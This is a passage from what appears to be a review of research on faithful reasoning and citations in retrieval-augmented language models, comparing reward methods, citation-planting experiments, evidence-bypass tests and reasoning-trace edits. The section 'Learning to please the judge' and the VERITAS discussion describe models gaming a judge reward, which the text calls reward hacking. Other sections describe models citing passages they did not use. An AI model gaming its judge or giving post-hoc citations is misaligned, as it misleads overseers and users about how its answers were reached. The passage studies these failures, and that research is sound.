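Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on every training example would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers used it to label 27,000 examples from Search-R1's runs and trained a smaller judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, to predict those labels. On 100 examples labelled by one of the researchers, the smaller judge matched the human label 91 times and Claude matched it 85 times. The sample is too small to show that the smaller judge is more accurate than Claude.

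The timing of the new rewards also mattered. For the first pass through the training data, the agent received only the outcome reward. The link rewards then rose to full strength over the next half pass. The table gives averages over seven datasets, with the smaller judge scoring the information-to-thought link.

| Reward | Exact match | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
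| Answer only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Answer and format | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Answer and information to thought | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Answer and thought to answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| Answer and both links | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |
| Answer and information to thought, from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 | not reported |

With both link rewards, the information-to-thought score rose by 8.5 points and the thought-to-answer score by 6.2 points. Xu and colleagues report these as gains of about 14% and 7.7%, relative to the starting scores. Exact match rose by 1.4 points. Three further runs with only the information-to-thought reward had averages between 0.442 and 0.446, so that result is stable. Xu and colleagues did not repeat Search-R1's training, so it is unclear how much its accuracy would vary between runs.

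### CRAFT: rewarding structure and citations

*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* introduced a training method called CRAFT for models that receive a fixed set of passages and do no searching. In its full format, the model writes a plan, a list of the documents it will rely on, its reasoning and an answer. Four rewards, each worth up to 1 point, add up to the total:

- *Format*: 1 if all the parts are there in the right order.
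- *Citations*: 1 if the listed documents are exactly the ones known to support the answer, 0.5 if at least one is right, and 0 otherwise.
- *Answer*: 1 for an exact match.
- *Judge*: the share of four checks that the trace passes. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed documents, leads to the answer, and makes claims that the cited documents support.

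This reward separates traces that have the same exact-match score. If trace A used this format and the judge made no mistakes, it would earn 4 points. Trace B would lose half a point for citing P3 instead of P2 and a quarter point for its false claim about Conti, leaving 3.25. Trace C should fail the checks on the plan and the answer and earn 3.5. Trace D would earn 4, the same as A. The citation reward depends on listing the right documents, whether or not the model used them.

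The table gives exact match and the share of traces the judge considered consistent overall, both in percent, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training | MuSiQue: exact match / judge | HotpotQA: exact match / judge | 2WikiMultihopQA: exact match / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| CRAFT without the judge reward | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
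| Full CRAFT | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the three rewards that need no judge. Adding the judge reward raised both numbers by only about two points. The paper compares CRAFT with and without this reward in four formats on three datasets, and the reward helped in all twelve cases.

The untrained model's answer to one MuSiQue question shows the kind of error that CRAFT is meant to correct. The question was about the average income in the country of a television show's creator. The model correctly identified the creator as Aaron Spelling, but mixed him up with someone else and concluded that he was English. It still gave the American income, which was the right answer. After training, the model went from Spelling to the United States to the income figure, citing a document for each step.

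Training worked less well on questions about news articles, which the model had not seen in training. Exact match rose from 56.6 to 63.5%, and the share of consistent traces rose from 19.0 to 48.7%. At least one in seven of the trained model's traces on these questions had the right answer but failed the judge's overall test.

### GRACE: rewarding each step

Pham and colleagues built a step reward by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the labels in the GRACE training set to mark each step of a trace as faithful or unfaithful. They then trained three Qwen3 models to answer questions from fixed passages, first with only F1 as the reward for the answer, and then with F1 plus the share of steps marked faithful. Both rewards also penalized answers in the wrong format.

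The last two columns of the table give the average share of faithful steps according to two larger models.

| Model and reward | F1, Wikipedia questions | F1, exam questions | Faithful steps (Qwen3.5-27B) | Faithful steps (Gemma 4 31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 17.7 | 50.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B, answer | 39.1 | 53.5 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B, answer and steps | 40.1 | 56.0 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
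| 4B, untrained | 49.1 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B, answer | 53.8 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B, answer and steps | 55.2 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B, untrained | 53.2 | 69.7 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B, answer | 60.2 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B, answer and steps | 63.5 | 73.9 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Training with only the answer reward more than doubled the smallest model's F1 on the Wikipedia questions but lowered its share of faithful steps from 67.7% to 63.6%. That share fell less for the 8B model and rose slightly for the 4B model. Adding the step reward raised every score at every model size.

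Outcome rewards therefore don't always make traces worse. CRAFT also supports this. In its two formats without a document list, the version without the judge reward is rewarded only for the answer and the format, yet the judge's scores still rose in five of six comparisons.

The step reward is averaged over steps, so trace C would earn it in full despite its missing link. Chu and colleagues found that training on well-supported traces made gaps between the steps and the answer more common. Pham and colleagues did not measure these gaps after training, so their model's steps may have become better supported while the gaps became more common.

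### The case that accuracy and faithfulness improve together

All three studies conclude that rewarding faithful reasoning helps a model find correct answers. This is plausible because a multi-hop answer depends on earlier steps. For example, an agent that overlooks Samuel Sachs in a passage is unlikely to identify Louisa Goldman's husband.

The training algorithm may be another reason. CRAFT and GRACE both used an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one the score (R − mean)/SD, where R is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are the group's. A tiny constant in the denominator avoids division by zero. If all the answers are right and only the answer counts, every score is 0 and the reward provides no training signal for that question. With a step reward added, traces with better steps score higher. This fits what Pham and colleagues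 saw with the 4B model, whose F1 in training levelled off at 0.62 to 0.64 with the answer reward alone but reached 0.65 to 0.66 with the step reward.

The accuracy results are the most reliable evidence, because exact match and F1 are computed without a judge that could inflate them. The gains from the added rewards are small, mostly one to three points, but they appear in nearly every comparison.

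The VERITAS results also give evidence against a close connection between thought scores and accuracy. The variant with the format reward was slightly more accurate than Search-R1, even though its thoughts scored far lower. Using the information-to-thought reward from the start of training gave the highest score for that link, 0.766, but accuracy was 1.4 points lower than when the reward was added later. Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking and suggest that the early reward kept the agent from exploring.

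Large gains in the link score and in accuracy didn't occur on the same datasets either. With the information-to-thought reward, the score for that link rose by 17 points on Natural Questions, but accuracy rose by only 0.4. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy rose by 4 points and the link score by only half a point. If better use of the passages had raised accuracy, the two should have risen together. The reward may have helped in some other way, such as by changing how the agent searches.

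The results therefore support a weaker claim than the researchers' own. A small, well-timed reward for the reasoning need not reduce accuracy and often raises it slightly, but the results don't establish that more faithful reasoning produced the extra correct answers.

### Learning to please the judge

Rewarding a model with a judge's score can improve its reasoning, but the score can also rise because the model learns to make unsound reasoning look better. Suppose that 60% of an agent's thoughts are sound, and that the judge passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. The agent scores 0.62. If training changes only how the unsound thoughts are written, and the judge now passes half of them, the score rises to 0.74. That gain of 0.12 is larger than the one VERITAS achieved. If the judge checks whether a thought considers the passages, a thought that ignores them might sometimes pass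 just because it starts with "According to the search results".

To rule this out, someone other than the judge has to check the traces after training. The table shows who checked them in each study.

| Study | Judge in the reward | Scorer after training | People who checked the trained model's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | A 14B Qwen model trained on Claude's labels | The same model | None |
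| CRAFT | Qwen3-30B-A3B | The same model | Two annotators, 500 traces |
| GRACE | A 4B Qwen model trained on three models' labels | Two larger models, from the families that supplied the labels | None |

VERITAS has the weakest check, since the small judge that provided the training reward also measured the improvement after training. Xu and colleagues argue that they avoided circularity because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the scoring, while a different Claude model labelled the reward model's training data. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the existing agents, not the one trained with VERITAS. The 100 human labels also come from Search-R1's runs.

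Some of the VERITAS results avoid this problem. The agent trained only on the information-to-thought reward improved from 0.808 to 0.869 on the thought-to-answer link, which was not part of its reward and is checked by a simple word search. The agent trained only on the thought-to-answer reward improved from 0.608 to 0.652 on the information-to-thought link, and the small judge had no part in its training. This second gain is hard to interpret because the paper's scores for the unmodified Search-R1 vary by as much. Its score from the small judge on Natural Questions was 0.712 in one comparison and 0.762 in another.

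CRAFT has better evidence. Human annotators applied the judge's four checks to traces that the trained 7B model had written for MuSiQue questions, and their verdicts matched the judge's 93% of the time. They found that 78.4% of the traces were properly supported by the documents, close to the judge's figure of 80.0%. If the model had learned to fool the judge on a large scale, the difference would have been bigger. But the judge passed 25 of the 108 traces that the annotators failed on document support. Nobody labelled traces from before training, so there is no human measure of how much the model improved.

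When CRAFT was trained without the judge reward, the judge's scores for it still rose by 12 to 23 points, even though the model had no opportunity to learn which outputs the judge scores highly. However, its training used lists of the correct supporting documents, which most developers won't have for their own questions.

After training in two of the formats, the smallest CRAFT model, with half a billion parameters, got none of the answers right on any of the three datasets. Yet the judge considered 84 to 92% of its traces consistent, up from 2 to 14% before training. The same model answered 24 to 37% of the questions correctly when trained to give only an answer. It may have learned to copy a sentence from a passage and give a wrong answer that matches it. Such a trace is useless, but it can be faithful to the documents and would pass most of the checks.

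In the GRACE experiment, the scorers are separate from the reward model but not independent of it. Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma 4 model were two of the three models that labelled its training data. The reward model learned to imitate the three models' judgments, so if they all miss the same kind of error, it probably does too, and the scores after training won't reveal it. The fall from 67.7 to 63.6 is more trustworthy than the later rise, because the training that caused the fall didn't involve a judge.

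An independent check of any of these methods could be small. People could label 400 thoughts or steps the model produced before training and 400 it produced after, without knowing which were which. If the share of sound ones rose from 60% to 70%, the difference would be about three standard errors.

Even perfect labels would show only that the traces had become better arguments. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* says that its faithfulness score describes the written trace and is not meant to recover the computation behind it. None of the three studies changed a passage or a thought after training to see whether the answer changed too. An agent could raise every score in these experiments by learning to add a sound explanation to an answer it would have given anyway.

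## Editing the passages: does the answer rest on the source it cites?

Trace D could cite P1 and P2 correctly even if its answer, "Italy", came from the model's memory. An experimenter can detect this only by changing a passage and running the model again.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate two properties of a citation. It is *correct* if the cited passage supports the claim, and *faithful* if the passage also causally influenced the claim. They call it *post-rationalization* when a model answers from memory and then finds a passage that fits. In their example, a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a passage that supports this, so the citation is correct but unfaithful. If the model instead cited a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation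 would be neither correct nor faithful. Most citation scores, including the one in TRC Bench, measure only correctness.

### Planting words in an uncited passage

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to some other passage should not move it, as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
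2. The experimenter copies a short cited statement from the answer, usually a few words such as "Emperor penguin", and adds it to a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in place.
4. The experimenter checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for the statement.

They used questions from Natural Questions and Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. When they planted the words in a passage the model had judged relevant but had not cited, it cited that passage in 57% of cases. The rate was 55% for passages the model had cited for something else and 12% for random passages.

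The abstract reports this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", and later papers repeat the figure. This early result comes from one model, one dataset and the placement with the highest rate. It also covers only the 63 to 70% of reruns in which the old statement reappeared. If the model never cited the altered passage in the other reruns, the rate over all reruns would be 36 to 40%. Most importantly, the figure measures how often planted words attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

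### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and planted four consecutive words from a sentence.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, which was about Ledger and mentioned the role. Passage 4 summarized an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

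A count of such cases needs a comparison, because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran a control without the planted words and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

The table gives their results for the Qwen model on Natural Questions.

| Where the words went | What counts as a citation | With planted words | Without them | Difference (points) |
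|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage, uncited | For the same claim | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| Passage from another question | For the same claim | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | Anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | For the same claim | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | +13.0 |

The raw rate in the third row greatly overstates post-rationalization. Across the study's four datasets, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its new answer in 79 to 90% of these cases. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because the experimenters had picked passages that the answer already cited, so planting words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the same claim, they found a genuine effect of 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues had looked at citations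 for the selected statement, so counting citations anywhere in the answer does not explain their 55%.

For uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, so a model that always picks the most probable next word repeats its original answer, in which it did not cite that passage for that claim. Subtracting the control rate therefore changes nothing here, and probably doesn't explain why the rate on Natural Questions was 57% in the first study and 14% in the second. Other differences between the studies could explain the gap. They used different models, and only Wallat and colleagues excluded reruns in which the statement did not reappear. Command R+ could also add a second citation and keep the first, whereas the Qwen model had to choose one.

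A stricter control would plant four unrelated words to test how often any edit at all leads the models to cite a passage. The closest evidence is from runs where Khan and Bhuyan swapped in a passage from another question and planted nothing in it. The models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so they rarely cite a passage just because it is out of place.

### Agents trained on outcome rewards

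Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards mainly for correct answers. These were Search-R1 and ReSearch, from the previous section, and R-Search, which was also rewarded for steps in its search. The table gives the attributable rate, in percent, for passages that were retrieved but not cited. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses web pages.

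| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The original model's citations followed the planted words for about 1 in 7 claims on Natural Questions and HAGRID, 1 in 11 on QAMPARI, and 1 in 34 on RAGTruth. None of the agents did detectably better. R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, where its rate was 3.0 points higher than the original model's (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). This was the only statistically significant change, and it lost significance under two alternative ways of running the test.

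This does not prove that the training had no effect. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, a drop of that size would halve the rate, and the confidence interval for Search-R1 (−6.9 to +4.2 points) does not quite exclude it. On RAGTruth, a 7-point improvement was impossible because the original rate was 2.9%.

Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This kept search differences out of the comparison, but it took the agents out of the setting they were trained for, and an agent might behave differently when citing a page it chose to look up. Search-R1 also replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the rates cover somewhat different questions. Still, one would expect this result from training with a reward that doesn't depend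 on citations.

### What a moved citation proves

A moved citation shows that the model's choice of citation is sensitive to wording. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the model cited a source it did not use, but they did not measure which source it used. The second run is a new computation on a changed prompt. In the first run, the model may have used passage 1 for Ledger's role and cited that passage faithfully. In the second, it may have used passage 1 again but cited the wrong passage number, or it may have used the planted words.

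The planted words may also give the model a reason to cite the altered passage. After the edit, passage 4 mentions the Joker and then continues "Heath Ledger plays the". A model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably treat this as support. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies.

An unchanged citation also doesn't prove that the answer rests on the cited passage, because a model that answers from memory and then looks for the best match will keep citing the passage about Ledger if that remains the best match. The planting rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations.

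Some evidence from a model's internal activations suggests that citing and answering can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation. The activation at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, although the question was the same in both runs. The model seems to encode that a name in the question also occurs in the document, and this helps trigger the citation. The activation at the answer itself did not have one of the strongest effects. If citations depend largely on matching names, a model could take an answer from one passage and cite another that mentions the same name. However, van Dort and Heuss studied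 one small model with a single document at a time and did not trace how it produced the answer, so they could not show that the two processes are separate.

Asking a model whether it used a document cannot replace testing whether it did. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues had four models answer simple factual questions and then report whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. Before asking for the report, the researchers replaced the document in the model's stored internal state. The report never changed, even though the models could quote the new document. When the researchers instead replaced the stored state of the question and answer with the state from another run with the same wording, the report matched the other run every time. The models were therefore relying on information stored while answering, without checking the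 document again. The researchers could not determine whether this information reflects that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available.

### Removing, replacing and duplicating evidence

A more direct approach is to change the evidence and check the answer instead of the citation. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, gave a model five retrieved passages and asked for an answer, a confidence level and a list of the passages it had used. They picked one passage, preferably one that the model had listed and that the dataset marks as supporting evidence, and ran the model three more times, once with the passage removed, once with it replaced by one that does not support the answer, and once with a second copy added. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

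| Passages | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 58.5 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| One removed | 28.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| One replaced | 27.0 | 37.0 | 49.0 |
| One duplicated | 58.5 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

Removing a single well-chosen passage halved Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA. Qwen answered 22% of the questions correctly with no passages, so removing just one eliminated most of the benefit of retrieval. This shows that for many of these questions, the answer depended on the passage. For example, Qwen correctly gave 9,984 as the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake, but changed its answer to "Unknown" when the passage about the county was removed.

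The instructions partly explain this effect. When the prompt included passages, the model had to answer only from them, so "Unknown" was the right reply even if it could recall the figure. In the condition without passages, the instructions were to use its own knowledge.

Jain and Vedam also report a "trace divergence" score, which combines changes in the answer, the confidence and the list of passages used. It averaged 0.63 on HotpotQA when they removed a passage. The score exaggerates how much the model's behaviour changed, because half of it depends on how much the lists from before and after the removal overlap, and a model cannot list a passage that is no longer there. If it first lists two passages and then only the one that remains, the score is 0.25 even if nothing else has changed. The changes in accuracy don't have this problem.

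### Why two removals do more harm than one

Jain and Vedam also tested 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages, removing the passages separately and together. Removing the first lowered F1 by an average of 20.5 points, removing the second by 18.6, and removing both by 49.3.

One reason is that two passages can each be enough to support the answer. A question about the *Animorphs* books came with an article on the series and another on one of its volumes, *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. Qwen answered correctly when either article was missing but named the wrong series when both were missing. Seven of the 51 questions followed this pattern. An experimenter who removed only one passage at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Either passage was enough in these cases, so Jain and Vedam are wrong to take them as a sign that the passages are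 jointly necessary.

The other reason is averaging across questions. Suppose that, of ten questions, four fail whenever the first passage is missing, four fail whenever the second is missing, one fails only when both are missing, and one never fails. Removing either passage alone makes four questions fail, and removing both makes nine fail. Either passage can substitute for the other in only one question, but the jump from four failures to nine looks like a strong interaction.

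Averaging seems to account for most of the difference in the experiment. For each question, Jain and Vedam compared the harm from removing both passages with the harm from the worse of the two single removals. The average difference was only 4.6 points. (The published averages fit together only if removing a passage sometimes improved the answer.)

Real documents often contain backup copies of a fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked questions about long reports, papers and financial filings, in which a figure from a chart often reappears in the text or the summary. In one of their two datasets, 19.5% of the test questions had a copy of a necessary fact outside the location that the dataset marks as the source. For facts that occurred more than once, GPT-6.1 Sol still gave 94% of its correct answers after the researchers masked the marked source, but only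 53% after they masked every copy they had found. The gap was 41 to 56 points across four models, though each model's figure is based on only 25 to 32 questions.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that masking a fact in one place shows whether that place was necessary, and masking every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read. If P1 and a film review both named Rinaldi as the director of *The Salt Road*, no combination of removals would show whether a citation of P1 was faithful. If the answer stays the same after every known copy is removed, it may come from memory, a guess or a copy that nobody found.

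### Evidence bypass

Removing a passage leaves the model without evidence, so it may answer from memory or decline to answer. Changing the fact in the passage to support a different answer tests whether the model follows the document. The archivist's correction, which changes Rinaldi's birthplace in P2 to Lugano, Switzerland, is one such edit.

*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from VERITAS, used this test to study a training method called on-policy distillation. In this method, a small student model writes its own answers and learns to match a larger teacher model's probabilities for each next word. The student was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the questions came from QASPER, a dataset about research papers on language processing. For each test question, the researchers changed one decisive fact in the paper the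 question was about, along with every mention that depended on it, so that the edited paper supported a different answer. Reviewers checked each pair of original and edited papers for leftover support for the old answer.

The researchers call it *evidence bypass* when a model answers correctly from the original paper and gives the same answer from the edited one. The bypass rate is the share of correct original answers that stay the same after the edit. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is for a modified training method the researchers designed to reduce bypass.

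| Measure | Before training | Standard distillation | Paired documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0 | 52.4 | 51.9 |
| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5 | 39.2 | 42.7 |
| Bypass rate | 20.1 | 35.8 | 25.9 |
| Declines to answer when the evidence is missing | 22.0 | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Claims in the response that the paper supports | 69.8 | 57.0 | 65.4 |

After standard distillation, the student model answered more questions about the original papers correctly, but it responded less to edits to them. An ordinary benchmark would show only the improvement. The same pattern appeared on a second dataset, PeerQA, where accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the original papers and fell by 2.6 points on the edited ones.

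The two bypass rates cover different sets of questions, because each includes only those the student answered correctly from the original papers, and it answered more correctly after training. Multiplying each rate by the accuracy on the original papers converts it to a share of all questions. The student gave the original answer to both versions for about 10% of all questions before training and about 19% after it, so the increase remains when both rates are measured over the same questions.

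When the researchers paraphrased the decisive passage without changing its meaning, accuracy rose from 48.7 to 51.9%, almost as much as on the original papers, so general confusion about edited documents does not explain the result. Bypass rose most on questions where the student had most strongly preferred the original answer before training, without seeing any document. It rose from 12 to 17% in the quarter of questions with the weakest preference and from 29 to 49% in the quarter with the strongest. This suggests that the student was relying more on what it already believed.

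The prompt instructed the student model to use only the supplied document, although a model might have good reason to discount a paper that contradicts a published result it learned in training.

Xu and colleagues also show why training on ordinary data does not penalize bypass. If the training data pair the question about Rinaldi's country of birth only with the original P2, a model that reads P2 and a model that has simply learned to answer "Italy" will earn the same score. If the data also include the question with the Lugano version of P2, a model that ignores the document and always gives the same answer can get only one of the two right. Their argument does not explain why bypass increased on papers that were not in the training data.

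The modified method trains the student on both versions of each document and penalizes it unless the answer each version supports scores clearly higher than the other answer. This training kept 85% of the accuracy gain on the original papers and recovered 66% of the loss on the edited ones, but the bypass rate was still higher than before training.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the standard method but showed only the teacher the exact passage that determines the answer. The student's accuracy rose to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%. A student can therefore become more accurate without relying less on the document. However, this method requires someone to mark the decisive passage for every training question.

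## Editing the reasoning: does the answer depend on the stated steps?

A model may choose its answer from the retrieved passages and then use the same passages to write reasoning that fits. Editing the passages cannot reveal this, because the answer and the reasoning would both change. To test whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning, an experimenter has to keep the question and the passages the same, edit the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes.

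### Cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and swapping traces

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried two such edits on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's traces averaged four sentences. In the truncation test, they cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer at that point. If the model already gave its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably did not affect it.

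In the other test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The edit changed 24% to 20%. The model followed the mistaken step and calculated 6%, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67%.

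Reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did, probably because the larger one could more often answer without reasoning first. The gain in accuracy from reasoning was a poor predictor of how much the answers depended on it. Reasoning added only one percentage point of accuracy on a set of logic questions, yet those answers were more sensitive to cuts and mistakes in the reasoning than the answers on any other set except algebra.

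Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, used *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the effect that a change has through an intermediate variable from the effect it has directly. Here the intermediate variable is the trace. Let Y(q, r) be the model's answer to question q when it receives trace r. The researchers altered a question q₀ to get q₁, obtained a trace for each (r₀ and r₁), and compared accuracy on the original question's answer:

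- *Indirect effect* = accuracy of Y(q₀, r₀) − accuracy of Y(q₀, r₁)
- *Direct effect* = accuracy of Y(q₀, r₀) − accuracy of Y(q₁, r₀)

The answer depends heavily on the trace when the indirect effect is large, and on the question when the direct effect is large. In one example, the question q₀ is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and q₁ replaces Vulcan with Neptune. In the trace for q₁, Poseidon and Neptune are both gods of the sea. A model that relies on its trace may answer "yes" to q₀ when given the trace for q₁.

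GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when it received an altered trace. This is not necessarily a fault, because Paul and colleagues noticed that on maths problems GPT-4 often treated the altered steps as wrong and then wrote correct ones. Checking its reasoning in this way is enough to give a model a small indirect effect.

These early experiments used models that are now obsolete and questions without retrieved passages. When the passages are in the prompt, a model can recover from a damaged trace by reading them again, so an unchanged answer is harder to interpret.

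### When the trace and the passages disagree

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, dealt with this problem by making the trace and the passages support different answers. For questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, they made a second version of the supporting passages, replacing the answer throughout with another of the same type, such as one city with another. They kept 683 HotpotQA questions and 417 MuSiQue questions for which a separate model could find the intended answer in each version.

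Each tested model then wrote one trace from the original passages and one from the edited passages. The researchers kept a question only if each trace stated the answer supported by its own passages and did not mention the other answer. They then paired each version of the passages with each trace. The table shows the four pairings for the *Salt Road* question, where the edited P2 gives Rinaldi's birthplace as Lugano, Switzerland.

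| Passages at answer time | Trace written from | Answer that follows the passages | Answer that follows the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Italy | Italy |
| Original | Edited | Italy | Switzerland |
| Edited | Original | Switzerland | Italy |
| Edited | Edited | Switzerland | Switzerland |

The model answered in one of two ways, neither of which let it reason further. In *continuation*, the researchers gave the model the question and the passages in the prompt, inserted the stored trace into the thinking section of its output, and closed that section so that it could only write a short answer. In a *separate call*, they sent a new request with the question, the trace and the passages, in that order, and turned thinking mode off.

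When the trace and the passages agreed, the trace helped gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, equally in both settings. On HotpotQA, it raised accuracy by 4.7 points over the same set-up without a trace. When the trace and the passages disagreed, the answer followed the passages 24.0% of the time under continuation and 78.0% of the time with a separate call. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

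| Model and dataset | Gain from trace: continuation | Gain from trace: separate call | Follows passages in a conflict: continuation | Follows passages in a conflict: separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 4.7 | 4.7 | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
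| Gemma 4 E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

A model can rely almost completely on the trace and still gain little accuracy from it. Without a trace, gpt-oss-20b already answered about 92% of the HotpotQA questions correctly from the passages, so traces could have added at most about 8 points, even if the model had copied every trace's conclusion without looking at the passages. Deleting the trace measures how much the model's accuracy depends on it, while the conflicts show how far the model follows the trace when it is present.

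How closely a model follows its trace also depends on the order of the prompt. When Li and colleagues put the passages before the trace in the separate call, Gemma followed the passages 36 points less often on HotpotQA and Qwen 31 points less often. For these two models, most of the difference between the two settings came from which text was last. Order had a much smaller effect on gpt-oss-20b, 7 points on HotpotQA. Rearranging the prompt could therefore make the same model look more or less dependent on its reasoning.

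Telling the model to check its trace did not help, possibly because it had no opportunity to write out a check. Under continuation, Qwen3-14B followed the passages in 14.1% of HotpotQA conflicts without such an instruction and 12.9% with it. When the researchers let it reason again and presented the old trace as notes that might be outdated, it followed the passages in 86.6% of conflicts but wrote about twice as much text. This is relevant to systems that store their reasoning and reuse it after someone updates the documents.

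Memory explains only part of these results. Under continuation on HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b followed the trace 77% of the time when the trace gave the real answer and the passages gave the invented one. When the two answers were swapped, it followed the trace 62% of the time. Memory may matter more in larger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the researchers tested only with a separate call and on 149 questions, followed the trace in 54% of conflicts when the trace gave the real answer but only 16% when it gave the invented one.

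In the same study, removing all the passages at answer time but leaving the trace changed only 6.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers, while removing the trace changed 23.9%. The model had already used the passages to write the trace, so the smaller effect doesn't show that they were unimportant. Anyone who edits a passage to test whether an answer depends on it should therefore also have the model write a new trace.

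### How much the last line carries

Li and colleagues tested which part of a trace the answer depends on by giving two Qwen3 models different parts of their own traces under continuation, along with all the passages. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| What the model received as its trace | Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
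| Full trace | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| Last line only | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Everything except the last line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
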